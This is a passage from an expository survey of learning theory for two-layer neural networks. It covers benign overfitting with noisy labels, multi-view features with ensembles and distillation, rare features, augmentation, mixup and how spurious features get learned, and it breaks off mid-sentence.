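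Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, proved that this need not happen in high dimensions. Their inputs are single vectors that add the feature and the noise together, and their activation function is a smoothed "leaky" ReLU, which lets through a fraction of each negative input instead of replacing it with zero. An adversary may choose which labels to corrupt, as long as their share τ is below a small constant. After enough training, the network fits every training label, including the corrupted ones. With noise of standard deviation 1, its test error is at most

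τ + 2·exp(−n|μ|⁴ / Cd)

where C is a constant. The test labels contain errors at the same rate, so no classifier can be expected to do better than about τ. The network errs on the true labels only in the exponentially small remaining term.

The proof relies on the weights gᵢ of any two training examples staying within a constant factor of each other. In high dimension the inputs are almost perpendicular, so a step along one example changes the network's output mainly on that example. An example that lags behind has a larger gᵢ, so it gets larger steps along its own noise and catches up. The flipped examples therefore never reach the large weights they had in the calculation above, and the correctly labelled majority determines which direction γ moves.

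### The ordinary ReLU

Frei and colleagues' theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, so it can't show when memorisation becomes harmful. In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved both upper and lower bounds for the two-patch model with flipped labels and the ordinary ReLU (q = 1).

The ordinary ReLU has slope 1 for every positive input, so a coefficient no longer grows faster as it gets larger, and γ and the noise coefficients grow together. In each step, γ gains an amount proportional to |μ|² and the sum of the noise coefficients gains an amount proportional to σ²d, so their ratio stays at about SNR² throughout training. Since the noise total is spread over about n pictures, γ is roughly n·SNR² times as large as a single ρᵢ.

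The conditions of the theorem keep n·SNR² below 1, so each training picture's own noise contributes more to its output than the feature does. The network can nevertheless predict well. To see why, suppose that each ρᵢ is about 1 and consider a new picture:

- The feature contributes about γ, which is n·SNR².
- The memorised noise contributes about √(n/d), with a random sign. This is the same leftover as in the classifier built from noise alone, where 100 pictures in 10,000 dimensions gave about 0.1.

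The feature dominates if n·SNR² is much larger than √(n/d). Squaring the ratio of the two gives the quantity that determines the outcome:

n·d·SNR⁴ = n|μ|⁴ / (σ⁴d)

For example, with n = 1,000, d = 100 million and an SNR of 0.01, the feature contributes about 0.1 on a training picture and the picture's own noise contributes about 1, so the network fits its training data almost entirely by memorising. On a new picture, the feature still contributes 0.1, about thirty times as much as the memorised noise, which adds or subtracts only about 0.003. Here n·d·SNR⁴ is 1,000. For a network with q = 3, n·SNR³ would be 0.001, well within the harmful range.

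Kou and colleagues prove that when n|μ|⁴ is at least a constant times σ⁴d, the test error is at most τ plus a term that shrinks exponentially in n|μ|⁴/(σ⁴d), as in Frei and colleagues' bound. When n|μ|⁴ is below a smaller constant times σ⁴d, the test error is at least τ + 0.1. In both cases the network fits all its training labels.

In this result, a higher dimension helps if the SNR stays the same, because the memorised noise vectors are closer to perpendicular to any new noise. It hurts if |μ| and σ stay the same, because the noise patch gets longer and the SNR falls.

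In a small simulation, Kou and colleagues trained networks with ten neurons per group on 20 pictures, 10% of them with flipped labels. With |μ| = 5, σ = 1 and d = 100, n|μ|⁴/(σ⁴d) is 125, and the test error settled at 0.1, the lowest possible, while the training loss went to zero. They also tracked the network's output on each picture, counted as positive in the direction of the recorded label, and the largest and smallest outputs never differed by more than 6. The gap is bounded, as the proof requires, but a gap of 6 allows the weights gᵢ of two pictures to differ by a factor of up to 400, so the balance between pictures can be fairly loose in practice.

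A ReLU neuron's feature and noise coefficients grow together, but the network's predictions can still change as if it learned the feature first and memorised later. In the theorem that Han and Huang present, the network fits the flipped pictures last. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) describes the same sequence in terms of the coefficients. At first γ is larger than the noise coefficients. Later, for some flipped pictures, the average noise coefficient overtakes the average feature coefficient and the prediction switches. Han and Huang's theorem assumes that n·SNR² is of constant order. When n·SNR² is far below 1, as in the result of Kou and colleagues, ρᵢ exceeds γ almost from the start, so we should not expect a distinct early stage.

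Squaring the ReLU's output, so that q = 2, gives an intermediate case. The responses to the feature and to the noise each grow in proportion to their current size, so both grow exponentially, and n·SNR² determines which grows faster. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) shows that wrong labels can help when the SNR is low, if training flips a new random selection of a small share of the labels at every step. At first the feature and noise coefficients still grow exponentially, and memorised noise comes to dominate the output. The changing labels then keep the noise coefficients within a constant range while the feature coefficient γ continues to grow until it levels off, and the network ends with a low test error.

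### Data that no linear classifier can handle

A linear classifier could have solved every task so far. Meng, Zou and Cao (2023) point out in *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* that linear logistic regression has the same threshold on comparable data, n|μ|⁴ against σ⁴d. The result for the ordinary ReLU therefore doesn't show that the network benefits from having neurons that specialise.

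Meng and colleagues change the data so that specialisation is necessary. They take two perpendicular vectors, a and b. The feature patch is a + b or −(a + b) in class +1, and a − b or −(a − b) in class −1, so the label depends on whether a and b appear with the same sign. This is the XOR ("exclusive or") problem. A picture and its negative are equally likely and have the same label, but a linear classifier gives them opposite outputs, so it is right exactly half the time, whatever its weights.

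The two-layer ReLU network learns this task under the same condition as before, when n|μ|⁴ is above a constant times σ⁴d, and again fails when it is below a smaller constant times σ⁴d. Here |μ| is the length of the feature patch, and a small share of the labels may be wrong. A first-group neuron that starts with a positive response to a + b grows towards a + b, and one that starts with a negative response grows towards −(a + b), so the group learns to detect both versions. The two versions do not cancel because each patch passes through the ReLU separately, and a patch containing −(a + b) leaves a neuron that responds positively to a + b inactive.

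The proof requires the cosine of the angle between a + b and a − b to be below 1/2. For more similar patterns, Meng and colleagues have a weaker result, which leaves a gap between the conditions for success and failure. Their simulations used a cosine of 0.8, well outside the main theorem's range, with 10% of the labels flipped. Accuracy still depended on the number of pictures, the dimension and the feature strength almost only through n|μ|⁴/(σ⁴d), so the formula seems to hold beyond the cases the proof covers.

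A network can also memorise noise before it learns the shared feature. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a version of the XOR problem in which the feature and the noise are added together in one vector instead of occupying separate patches. Class +1 consists of two clusters centred on μ₁ and −μ₁, and class −1 of two centred on μ₂ and −μ₂. After one step of gradient descent, the network fits every training label, including the flipped ones, but its test accuracy is about 50%. Later it shows grokking, reaching nearly 100% test accuracy while still fitting all the training labels.

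The update rule explains the delay. At the start, the noise is much stronger than the feature, so it mostly determines which examples activate a neuron. Each neuron is therefore active on about as many examples from the cluster at μ₁ as from the one at −μ₁. Both clusters have the label +1, so their contributions to the neuron's update nearly cancel along μ₁, while the contributions along each example's own noise remain. After one step the network is close to a linear classifier, which in high dimension can fit all the training examples but cannot solve XOR. Because the cancellation is not exact, each neuron becomes slightly more responsive to one cluster than to its mirror image, and over further steps the neurons align with ±μ₁ and ±μ₂.

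The theorem assumes a first step that is large compared with the initial weights, and its guarantee ends after √n steps, so it doesn't describe what happens if training continues indefinitely. The order in which a network learns the features and fits the noise also depends on how strong the features are. Xu and colleagues note that earlier work used the same kind of data with stronger features and found that a network reaches perfect accuracy on the true labels before it fits the flipped ones. A pattern shared by many examples has an advantage only when those examples' contributions to a neuron point the same way.

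### Noise that differs between classes

A different objection, from Xu and Chen (2025) in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, is that practitioners rarely see the harmful phase these theorems predict. In experiments on real data, memorising unusual examples often improves accuracy. Xu and Chen attribute the mismatch to the theorems' assumption that noise has the same distribution in every class.

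In their model, the noise in a picture of class k is a random vector multiplied by a matrix Aₖ, which stretches it in the directions in which pictures of that class tend to vary. For instance, handwritten sevens vary in whether they have a crossbar, and handwritten twos in whether they have a loop. Memorising an unusual seven therefore makes the network respond more strongly to other sevens that are unusual in a similar way.

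Their theorem keeps the condition for learning the feature and adds another route to good predictions. Let nₖ be the number of training pictures in class k, and let ‖·‖ be the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Even with a weak feature, the network classifies sufficiently atypical pictures of class k well if

nₖ·‖AₖᵀAₖ‖² is large compared with nⱼ·‖AₖᵀAⱼ‖² for every other class j

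The left-hand side measures how much the noise of class k overlaps with itself, and the right-hand side measures how much it overlaps with the noise of class j. Overfitting is provably harmful only when the feature is weak and the noise of different classes overlaps too much. If all classes are the same size and have identical noise, the two sides are equal and the extra route disappears, leaving the same threshold as in Kou and colleagues' result.

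The condition also implies that adding pictures to other classes can weaken the guarantee for atypical pictures of class k. Xu and Chen connect this to Sagawa and colleagues' finding that discarding pictures from a majority group can reduce errors on a minority group. The connection is only suggestive, because a weaker guarantee doesn't prove that the actual error rises. Xu and Chen's "noise" also has more structure than the pure noise of the two-patch model. Its individual values are random, but it varies in directions that recur across a class, so part of what the network memorises from one picture is a weak feature that other pictures share.

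## Which features are learned when a class has several, or when some are rare

In the two-patch model, all pictures of a class share a single feature, but a photograph of a car may show wheels, headlights and windows, any one of which is enough to identify it. Data are called multi-view when most examples of a class contain several such features. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, showed that a network trained on multi-view data can learn one feature per class and then stop learning new ones.

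### The four-feature example

Their example has two classes and four perpendicular feature vectors, of which v₁ and v₂ belong to class 1 and v₃ and v₄ to class 2. In class 1, 80% of pictures contain both v₁ and v₂ at full strength, 10% contain only v₁ and 10% only v₂. Every class 1 picture also contains v₃ or v₄ at a tenth of full strength, much as a car's headlight can look a little like a cat's eye. Class 2 follows the same pattern with the two pairs of features swapped.

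During training, the network quickly learns one feature of each class, say v₁ and v₃. Since v₁ appears in 90% of class 1 and v₃ in 90% of class 2, the network now classifies 90% of the training pictures correctly. It fits the remaining 10% by memorising their noise, which doesn't help with new pictures. Training accuracy is therefore 100% and test accuracy about 90%. (A few of the remaining test pictures would come out right by luck.)

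The network does not learn v₂ even though 90% of class 1 contains it. Suppose class 1 has 500 training pictures. Each picture contributes to the weight updates in proportion to gᵢ, which is 1/2 at the start. The 450 pictures that contain v₂ therefore initially contribute a total of 225 to learning it, the same as for v₁. Once the network has learned v₁ well enough to output 5, gᵢ falls to 0.007 for every picture with v₁. The 400 pictures that contain both features now contribute only 2.7 to learning v₂, and the 50 with v₂ alone contribute 25, so the total has dropped from 225 to less than 28.

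The network could still learn v₂ from those 50 pictures if it did so before memorising their noise. When the activation function cubes its input (q = 3) and the SNR is 0.2, the network learns a feature that appears in c pictures c × 0.008 times as fast as it memorises the noise of one picture. This ratio is 3.6 for a feature in 450 pictures, so the network learns that feature before it memorises the noise, but it is only 0.4 for v₂, so the network memorises the noise in those 50 pictures first.

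The number of leftover pictures therefore matters, not only their share of the training set. With ten times as much data of the same kind, 500 pictures would contain v₂ alone, and the network would have time to learn it. Allen-Zhu and Li avoid this case in their theorem by assuming that single-view pictures are scarce. With k classes, there are about k^0.2 of them per class, which would be two or three for 100 classes.

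### Why the random start decides

The features v₁ and v₂ are equally common, so in this example the random starting weights determine which one the network learns. For q = 3, the reciprocal of a neuron's response to a feature falls at the same constant rate for both features until the response grows large. Suppose the neuron that becomes the detector for class 1 starts with a response of 0.010 to v₁ and 0.005 to v₂. The reciprocals are 100 and 200. By the time the first has fallen to zero, the second has fallen to 100, so the response to v₂ has only doubled.

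We call this time T. With 50 pictures left instead of 450, the response to v₂ would need another 9T to escape, but the noise of the leftover pictures escapes first, at 3.6T. If the two starting values had been swapped, the network would have learned v₂ and ignored v₁. If they had been 0.010 and 0.009, it would have learned both.

Such near-ties become negligible in the theorem as the number of classes grows, so the network learns exactly one of the two features for almost every class. Allen-Zhu and Li call the set of learned features "lottery winning". Even if one feature is consistently stronger than the other, the starting weights can still lead the network to learn the weaker one.

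According to the theorem, training accuracy is perfect and the test error lies between 0.49p and 0.51p, where p is the share of single-view pictures. Networks trained from different starting weights therefore have nearly the same accuracy, even though they rely on different features.

The network in the theorem has two layers and an activation function that raises small inputs to a high power but is linear for large ones. The high power suppresses faint traces of the wrong features. A linear classifier would add up these traces from all k² patches of a picture, and their total could be much larger than the feature itself.

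### Ensembles and distillation

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, which here have the same design and training data but different random starts. Suppose a test picture of class 1 contains only v₂ and a trace of v₃. About half the networks have learned v₂ and respond to it with strength 1. About half have learned v₃ and respond to the trace with strength at most 0.1. The average is about 0.5 for class 1 and at most about 0.05 for class 2, so the ensemble is right even though many of its members are wrong. With ten networks, the chance that none has learned v₂ is about one in a thousand. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a modest number of networks brings the error below 0.001p.

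Knowledge distillation transfers this improvement to a single network. A new network, the student, learns from both the true labels and the ensemble's output probabilities on the training pictures, such as "90% cat, 10% car". For a class 1 picture with both features and a trace of v₃, the ensemble's outputs for the two classes are in the ratio 2 to 0.1. A student that has learned v₄ but not v₃ gives 2 to 0. It already classifies the picture correctly, but it can match the ensemble's outputs only by learning v₃. Pictures that had stopped contributing to the gradient therefore contribute again, and the student ends up with all four features and an error below 0.001p.

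In self-distillation, the teacher is a single network of the same design as the student. The student learns the teacher's features in addition to its own. For about half the classes, the two networks have learned different features, so the student ends up with both. Its error falls from about p/2 to about p/4, and the theorem's upper bound is 0.26p.

### Tests on image networks

In 2020 Allen-Zhu and Li compared these predictions with the behaviour of standard image networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table's first row gives test accuracies for ResNet-28-2, a 28-layer network. The second row gives them for a lazy model, which is linear in the fixed tangent-kernel features of a smaller ResNet.

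| | Single network | Ensemble of ten | Ten networks trained as one | Distilled from the ensemble | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38% | 81.13% | 73.18% | 79.03% | 78.12% |
| Lazy ResNet | 31.90% | 38.32% | 41.47% | 31.38% | 27.64% |

Ensembles help in both rows, but apparently for different reasons. In the lazy regime, each model has its own random set of fixed features. Ten models together have ten times as many features, and training them as one model finds a better combination than averaging the models does. Distillation fails because a single model cannot acquire the other nine models' features.

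Training ten ordinary ResNets as one gave no benefit. The multi-view account can explain this, because once any of the ten has learned v₁, the gradient shrinks towards zero for all of them. Much wider ResNets gained up to half a percentage point from joint training, but far less than from an ensemble. The student network kept more than half of the ensemble's advantage, so a single ResNet can clearly represent features that it doesn't learn from the labels alone.

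Allen-Zhu and Li argue against the common alternative explanation that ensembles average out the random failures of individual networks. They point out that the ten ResNets all reached about 100% training accuracy, and that their test accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.23 points. They also trained networks on artificial Gaussian data with no multi-view structure. Ensembles trained on this data were barely better than single networks, and often worse, even when 10% of the labels were wrong.

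If students learn most of the ensemble's features, ensembling the students should improve accuracy only slightly. Ten distilled ResNet-28-2 students averaged 78.94%, and their ensemble reached 80.35%. This gain of 1.4 points is smaller than the original networks' 4.75, as expected, but the students evidently still differ in useful ways. They also fall about two points short of the ensemble that taught them, whereas in the theorem a student is as good as that ensemble.

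Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether real data have several views by training new networks on the output of an intermediate layer of a trained ResNet. They split the output's channels, each of which responds to a different pattern, into eight groups and trained a network on each group. In one version with 64 channels, a single network's accuracy fell from 76.12% with all channels to 69.21% with eight. An ensemble of eight such networks, which together covered all the channels, reached 78.20%, compared with 79.63% for an ensemble of networks with full inputs. For a wider ResNet, even the single networks lost only about two points.

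So an eighth of the channels is often enough to classify a picture, and the different groups complement each other. This supports the assumption about the data, though the channels come from a trained network, which may have created some of the redundancy. The result doesn't test the other half of the argument, that a network with access to all the views stops after learning a few. More direct evidence for that comes from heat maps showing that ten ResNets recognised the same cars from different parts of the image.

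### Repeated self-distillation

If each student adds its own features to its teacher's, then using the student as the next teacher should improve accuracy again. Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Revisiting Self-Distillation* by running three rounds on CIFAR10 with two standard networks. The table gives the runs in which the student's loss put a weight of 0.2 on the true labels and 0.8 on the teacher's outputs.

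| | Teacher | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 95.57% | 95.80% | 95.58% | 95.62% |
| ResNet18, augmented data | 97.15% | 97.24% | 97.39% | 97.44% |
| VGG16 | 94.39% | 94.45% | 94.25% | 94.25% |

Pham and colleagues conclude that the multi-view account may not fully explain self-distillation. But their test is less decisive than it looks. With two features per class, the account predicts that the error on single-view pictures falls from p/2 to p/4 to p/8 and so on with each round of self-distillation, so each gain should be half the previous one. The first gain for ResNet18 was 0.23 points, so the second should be about 0.12, which is no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Allen-Zhu and Li had themselves noticed that further rounds added very little.

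The account explains the declines less well, because a student that inherits its teacher's features should not get worse. Without augmentation, ResNet18 fell back to roughly its original accuracy in the second round at all three weightings that Pham and colleagues tried.

Their own explanation is that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights barely increase the loss. On CIFAR10, flatness improved in the first round and then fluctuated, much as accuracy did. But flatness does not reliably track accuracy either. An optimiser designed to find flat minima gave ResNet18 a higher accuracy (96.25%) than self-distillation did, although its minima were less flat. On a dataset of house numbers, the first student was 0.7 points more accurate than its teacher but had a sharper minimum by both measures that Pham and colleagues used.

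The single-round gain seems robust. Pham and colleagues found it with much stronger teachers than earlier studies used, including a rise in accuracy from 78.22% to 80.71% on CIFAR-100. The multi-view theorem shows one way such a gain can arise, but these experiments don't establish that this is the main way.

### Rare features

A network can also miss a feature because few pictures contain it. Suppose most of the cows in a training set face right. The network may then learn to detect right-facing cows and memorise the others. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, analyse a version of the two-patch model in which each picture contains one of K perpendicular features, some much more common than others. If a feature appears in a share r of the n training pictures, the network fails to learn it when

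n·r·SNR^q is far below 1

This is the condition for a single feature with n replaced by n·r, the number of pictures that contain it. With 10,000 pictures, an SNR of 0.1 and q = 3, a feature in 95% of the pictures gives n·r·SNR^q = 9.5, so the network learns it. A feature in the other 5% gives 0.5, so the network memorises those 500 pictures individually.

Shen and colleagues prove that when one feature is common and the others are rare in this sense, gradient descent fits every training picture without learning any of the rare features. On new pictures with a rare feature, the network does little better than guessing, so its test error is close to half the rare features' combined share. The proof covers training only until the network first fits all the training pictures by a clear margin. The network might still learn the rare features with longer training, although the gradients should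 be small by then.

The theorem describes a limit of extremely high dimension. For one choice of parameters that satisfies its assumptions, d = 10 billion gives about 2,000 pictures and four features. Even then, n·r·SNR³ is 1.0 for the common feature and 0.33 for the rare ones, so the two are not clearly separated.

The neural network's difficulty comes from its nonlinearity. A simple linear classifier whose weight vector is the average of all training patches, each multiplied by its picture's label, learns a feature if r is above 1/(SNR²·√(nd)). With 10,000 pictures, an SNR of 0.1 and d = 100 million, the threshold is 0.01%, so this classifier learns the feature that appears in 5% of pictures. In the network, the self-reinforcing growth of responses favours a common feature over the noise, but it favours the noise over a rare feature because the initial response to the noise is larger. However,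 faint traces of the wrong features in many patches can cause the linear classifier to make mistakes.

### Data augmentation

Data augmentation means adding altered copies of the training pictures, such as mirror images or slightly shifted versions. In the example, adding a mirror image of each picture gives 20,000 pictures, half facing each way. Both features now appear in 10,000 pictures and score 10, so the network learns both. More generally, Shen and colleagues prove that if the alterations turn each feature into all the others equally often, gradient descent learns all K features and the test error is close to zero.

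Showing the network the same 500 left-facing cows twenty times would not have this effect. Repetition multiplies the pull of each picture's noise as much as the pull of the feature, so their ratio stays at 0.5. Mirroring works because it turns a right-facing cow into a left-facing one and leaves the picture's noise nearly perpendicular to the original noise.

Augmentation is usually thought to help by teaching a network to ignore changes such as shifts. To test whether this is necessary, Shen and colleagues trained a small ResNet on 50,000 CIFAR10 pictures, a mix of independent photographs and fixed, altered copies of them. When at least half the pictures were independent, so that no photograph had more than one copy, a copy was almost as useful as a new photograph. One copy is probably too few to teach a general rule about shifts, but it does show the network the same feature in a new place.

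Adding training data can even lower accuracy if the new examples all show the common feature. In an artificial task, Shen and colleagues placed a feature at one of 15 positions in a short row of pixels. They compared training on a balanced set with training on the same set plus many more examples with the feature at a single position. Unless the noise was very strong, the larger set gave equal or lower accuracy on balanced test data, even though the network was convolutional and applied the same filters at every position.

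Augmentation can also make an unwanted pattern harder to learn. Shen and colleagues added a fixed row of random pixel values to some CIFAR10 training photographs of cats and dogs, for example in row 9 for cats and row 22 for dogs, but not to the test pictures. In one experiment, they randomly shifted only this row up or down by as much as two pixels in each pass through the data. Test accuracy improved, even though the row still revealed the class perfectly, since it stayed in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. In terms of the theory, one pattern had become five, each seen only a fifth as often. Randomly cropping the whole picture often helped more, presumably because it also varied the useful features.

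### Mixup

Augmentation such as mirroring helps only with some rare features, because a mirror image can't turn a brown cow into a black one. Mixup blends pairs of training pictures, for example 70% of one and 30% of another, and blends their labels in the same proportion. Zou, Cao and colleagues show how mixup can help a network learn a rare feature that has no particular relation to the common one (*The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, 2023).

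In Zou and colleagues' model, each class has a common feature and a rare one, and the share of pictures with a rare feature shrinks as n^(−3/4), where n is the number of pictures. With 10,000 pictures, about ten have a rare feature. The activation function squares its input. Under standard training, the network's response to a rare picture's noise grows about ten times as fast as its response to the rare feature, so the network memorises the noise. Zou and colleagues prove that the test error is at least the share of rare pictures divided by 2.01.

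Suppose a picture with the common feature v is blended with a picture of the same class that has the rare feature v′. If the two features fall in the same patch, the patch contains 0.7v + 0.3v′. A neuron that already responds to v responds to this patch, and gradient descent adds a multiple of the whole patch, including the v′ part, to the neuron's weights. The neuron therefore learns v′ along with v, and this learning no longer depends on a weak response to v′ alone.

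Blending across classes could attach a rare feature to the wrong class, but early in training the updates that would do so cancel. Suppose a neuron for class 1 has a response a to v, and v is blended with u′, the rare feature of class 2. When v has weight 0.7, the blended label is 70% class 1. The network gives each class 50% early in training, so the neuron's weights gain a multiple of 0.2 × 0.7a × 0.3 along u′. When v has weight 0.3, the label is 30% class 1 and the change is −0.2 × 0.3a × 0.7, which cancels the first. If v is instead blended with v′, which has the same label, both blends add a positive amount along v′.

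With Mixup, the test error comes close to zero at some point in training. The network still responds much more weakly to the rare feature than to the common one, but strongly enough to outweigh the faint traces of wrong features in a new picture.

Two experiments by Zou and colleagues fit this explanation. On CIFAR10, Mixup still helped when they blended the labels in a different proportion from the images, which counts against the older idea that Mixup works by making the network behave linearly between examples. The theory also implies that the benefit arises early in training, while the common feature is growing. When they switched Mixup off partway through, accuracy was about as good as with Mixup throughout, and sometimes better.

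### Large learning rates

A large learning rate can help a network learn a neglected feature by a different mechanism, known as benign oscillation. A calculation with one neuron and one picture illustrates it. The picture has a strong feature and a weak one with a tenth of its squared length. The neuron's responses to them are a and b, the output is a² + b², and the target is 1. Under a squared-error loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies

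a by 1 + k·(1 − output)

b by 1 + (k/10)·(1 − output)

where k is proportional to the learning rate. If k is small, a grows until the output is 1. Both factors are then 1, and b stops growing while it is still close to its small starting value.

If k is 1.17, the steps overshoot and the output keeps alternating between about 0.57 and 1.29. The response a is multiplied by 1.5 in one step and by 0.67 in the next, which brings it back to where it was. The weak response b is multiplied by 1.05 and then by 0.967, so it grows by 1.5% every two steps. If it starts small enough, it grows more than a thousandfold in 1,000 steps. The oscillation dies out once the weak feature supplies about a sixth of the output.

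With a small learning rate, the error vanishes as soon as the strong feature is enough to fit the data. Oscillation at a large learning rate keeps the error from vanishing, and the error's average over time is slightly positive, which is enough to make the weak response grow. The calculation doesn't assume that the weak feature is a core feature, so a large learning rate could equally bring out a spurious one. If the rate is too large, training diverges.

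### When memorising individual examples helps

In the theorems on multi-view data and rare features, the leftover pictures contribute nothing to accuracy on new data. The network fits them through their noise, which the theorems assume is independent between pictures. That assumption is doubtful for the many real datasets that are long-tailed, meaning that a large number of unusual types appear only a few times each. Xu and Chen showed, with noise that varies differently in each class, that what a network memorises from one unusual picture can help it classify others that are unusual in a similar way.

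In simulations with five classes and 100 training pictures per class, the shared feature was extremely weak. Test accuracy was still close to its maximum when the noise overlapped strongly within each class and little between classes. Under the two-patch model with identical noise in every class, the same networks would have done no better than chance.

Xu and Chen also tested the idea on handwritten digits and CIFAR10. They scored each training picture by how much its removal would reduce the measured variation within its class. The high-scoring pictures were scrawled digits and objects that are hard to recognise. Removing them before training lowered test accuracy significantly more than removing the same number of low-scoring pictures. This shows that unusual examples are valuable, but not that their value comes from memorisation, because removing them also makes rare features rarer, which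 would hurt a network that learns those features in the ordinary way.

The theorem is also limited by its definition of a long-tailed test picture as one whose noise strongly activates the trained network's neurons for the correct class. Its guarantee therefore covers pictures on which memorisation has already produced a response favouring the correct class, and identifying them requires the trained network.

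Even so, the result changes how we should interpret the 10% of pictures that the network memorises in the four-feature example. As with the lone otterhound and its lawn, a network that memorises a car photographed from the front is likely to store the headlights, which are a useful feature, along with the irrelevant street behind them.

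## How the same process learns spurious features

In the four-feature example, it hardly mattered whether the network learned v₁ or v₂, because either one identifies the class. Now suppose v₁ is snow and v₂ is the shape of a wolf. A network that learns the snow and memorises the few training images of wolves without snow has perfect training accuracy, but it fails on new images of wolves in a meadow.

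There is a short argument for expecting this:

1. Gradient descent learns a pattern sooner if the pattern is frequent, strong and simply related to the label.
2. Whether the pattern will still predict the label in use has no effect on training.
3. So a network can learn a spurious feature before the core feature.
4. Once the network fits most examples through one feature, the gradient for learning others shrinks.
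5. So the network can go on relying on the spurious feature.

In the two-patch model, a feature escapes sooner if it is longer or appears in more pictures, which supports the claim about frequency and strength. Fazla and Hashemi have data on frequency from Waterbirds, a dataset that artificially combines birds and backgrounds. They trained networks on different tenths of the dataset and measured accuracy on the worst group, such as water birds against land. Worst-group accuracy was 62.2% with a random tenth and 92.7% with a tenth in which the groups were balanced, while average accuracy fell only from 96.7% to 93.7%. Shen and colleagues used the same effect in reverse by randomly shifting a tell-tale row of pixels, which made each version of the spurious pattern rarer.

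Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and often to rely on them, which is known as simplicity bias. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which small networks relied on a simple feature even when it was slightly less predictive than a complex one. In photographs, simplicity and strength usually occur together, because a background is both plainer and larger than the bird in front of it, so separating their effects requires artificial data.

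The second claim follows from the update rule, which depends only on the training data. But it needs qualifying, because in most of the datasets below the core feature predicts every training label, while the spurious feature predicts only 90% to 99% of them. The minority examples, in which the two features disagree, are evidence against the spurious feature. How much the network relies on that feature therefore depends largely on how strongly these few examples affect the weight updates.

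### The speed condition

Fazla and Hashemi work out which feature leads at the start of training. Let y be the label and let a be +1 or −1 depending on the background. A share α of all training pictures belongs to the majority, where a = y. The network is in the lazy regime, and its output is the sum of a core part and a spurious part with separate weights. Each part has its own tangent kernel:

K_c(x, x′) = β_c·y·y′

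K_s(x, x′) = β_s·a·a′

The strengths β_c and β_s measure how far a training step on one picture moves the output on another picture through each feature.

At the start, each picture's error under the logistic loss is y/2 on average. Every picture pushes the core part towards the correct label, so the core part moves that way at the rate β_c/2. Majority pictures push the spurious part towards predicting the label from the background, and minority pictures push it the other way. The net push is α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1, which gives a rate of β_s(2α − 1)/2. The spurious feature therefore leads when

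β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

Suppose β_s = 2 and β_c = 1. If α = 0.95, the left-hand side is 1.8 and the spurious feature leads. On a minority picture, the core part moves the output in the right direction at a rate of 0.5 and the spurious part moves it in the wrong direction at a rate of 0.9, so the loss rises at first. If α = 0.7, the left-hand side is 0.8 and the loss on minority pictures falls from the start. The two rates are equal at α = 0.75.

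In a more general version, the strengths of the core feature and the background vary from picture to picture. The loss on a minority picture then rises only if its background is strong enough relative to its core feature. For example, the network may classify a water bird correctly from the start if the background is a faint strip of land, but not if it is a vivid forest.

Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and, for images of land birds on land backgrounds, recorded its outputs for the bird alone and for the background alone. The background outputs converged much faster, which fits this picture. Fazla and Hashemi also tested the condition on a linear model, and the model's behaviour on minority examples changed as predicted. However, β in that test is the length of a feature, while the kernel strength of a linear model is the length squared. The test therefore supports the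 trade-off between strength and frequency more than it supports the exact boundary.

The theorem assumes the lazy regime, so a spurious feature can have an advantage without feature learning, even in a model whose representation is completely fixed.

The theorem covers only an initial stretch of training, and in this model the spurious part's lead cannot last. If we follow the same equations further with α = 0.95, the spurious part levels off at about 1.5, where the few badly fitted minority pictures push it down as hard as the many well-fitted majority pictures push it up. The core part keeps growing because all the pictures push it the same way, and eventually the model classifies every minority picture correctly. A lasting failure requires something more, such as features that compete within the same neurons.

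### An XOR rule with a linear shortcut

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses such a competition. Each input is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label follows the XOR rule, y = −x₁·x₂, so it is +1 when the first two entries differ. The third entry, x₃, is the shortcut. It equals the label with probability 1 − λ, so a small λ means a strong spurious correlation. The remaining entries are coin flips.

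The network has two layers. Each ReLU neuron has a weight vector w and an output weight a, which determines how the neuron's response affects the prediction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers together, computing each step from a random batch of examples. Each batch contains new examples, so the network cannot memorise the minority.

Early in training, x₃ has the advantage because the growth of its weight, w₃, barely depends on the neuron's other input weights. The update to w₃ is proportional to a times the average of y·x₃ over the inputs that activate the neuron, and that average is about 1 − 2λ whatever the other weights are. The update to w₁ is proportional to a times the average of y·x₁, which simplifies to −x₂ because x₁² = 1. Since x₂ is a fair coin flip, this average is zero unless the neuron is already more active for one value of x₂ than for the other, which depends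 on w₂. So w₁ and w₂ can grow only through each other, starting from tiny random values. The first update to w₃ is larger by a factor of about √d, or 100 when d = 10,000.

Training then goes through these phases:

- **Alignment.** In about half the neurons, w₃ and a start with opposite signs. The push on w₃ corrects this within about √(log d / d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate.
- **Rapid growth.** A larger w₃ makes a grow faster and vice versa, so both grow exponentially. After about log(log d)/η more steps, x₃ determines the prediction for nearly every input. The XOR weights are also growing exponentially but are far behind.
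- **Suppression.** For the rest of training, w₃ grows more slowly and the XOR weights hardly grow at all.

The spurious feature x₃ suppresses the learning of XOR for two reasons. First, the network's output by now has about the same size, γ, on all inputs, and is correct for the majority and wrong for the minority. The gradient from majority examples shrinks roughly as e^(−γ), because the network already fits them. Minority examples still have a large gradient, but they are only a share λ of the data. Second, a neuron can learn XOR only from inputs near its threshold, where x₁ and x₂ determine whether it is active. Once w₃ dominates, x₃ alone nearly always determines this.

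The shortcut weight itself changes in each step by about

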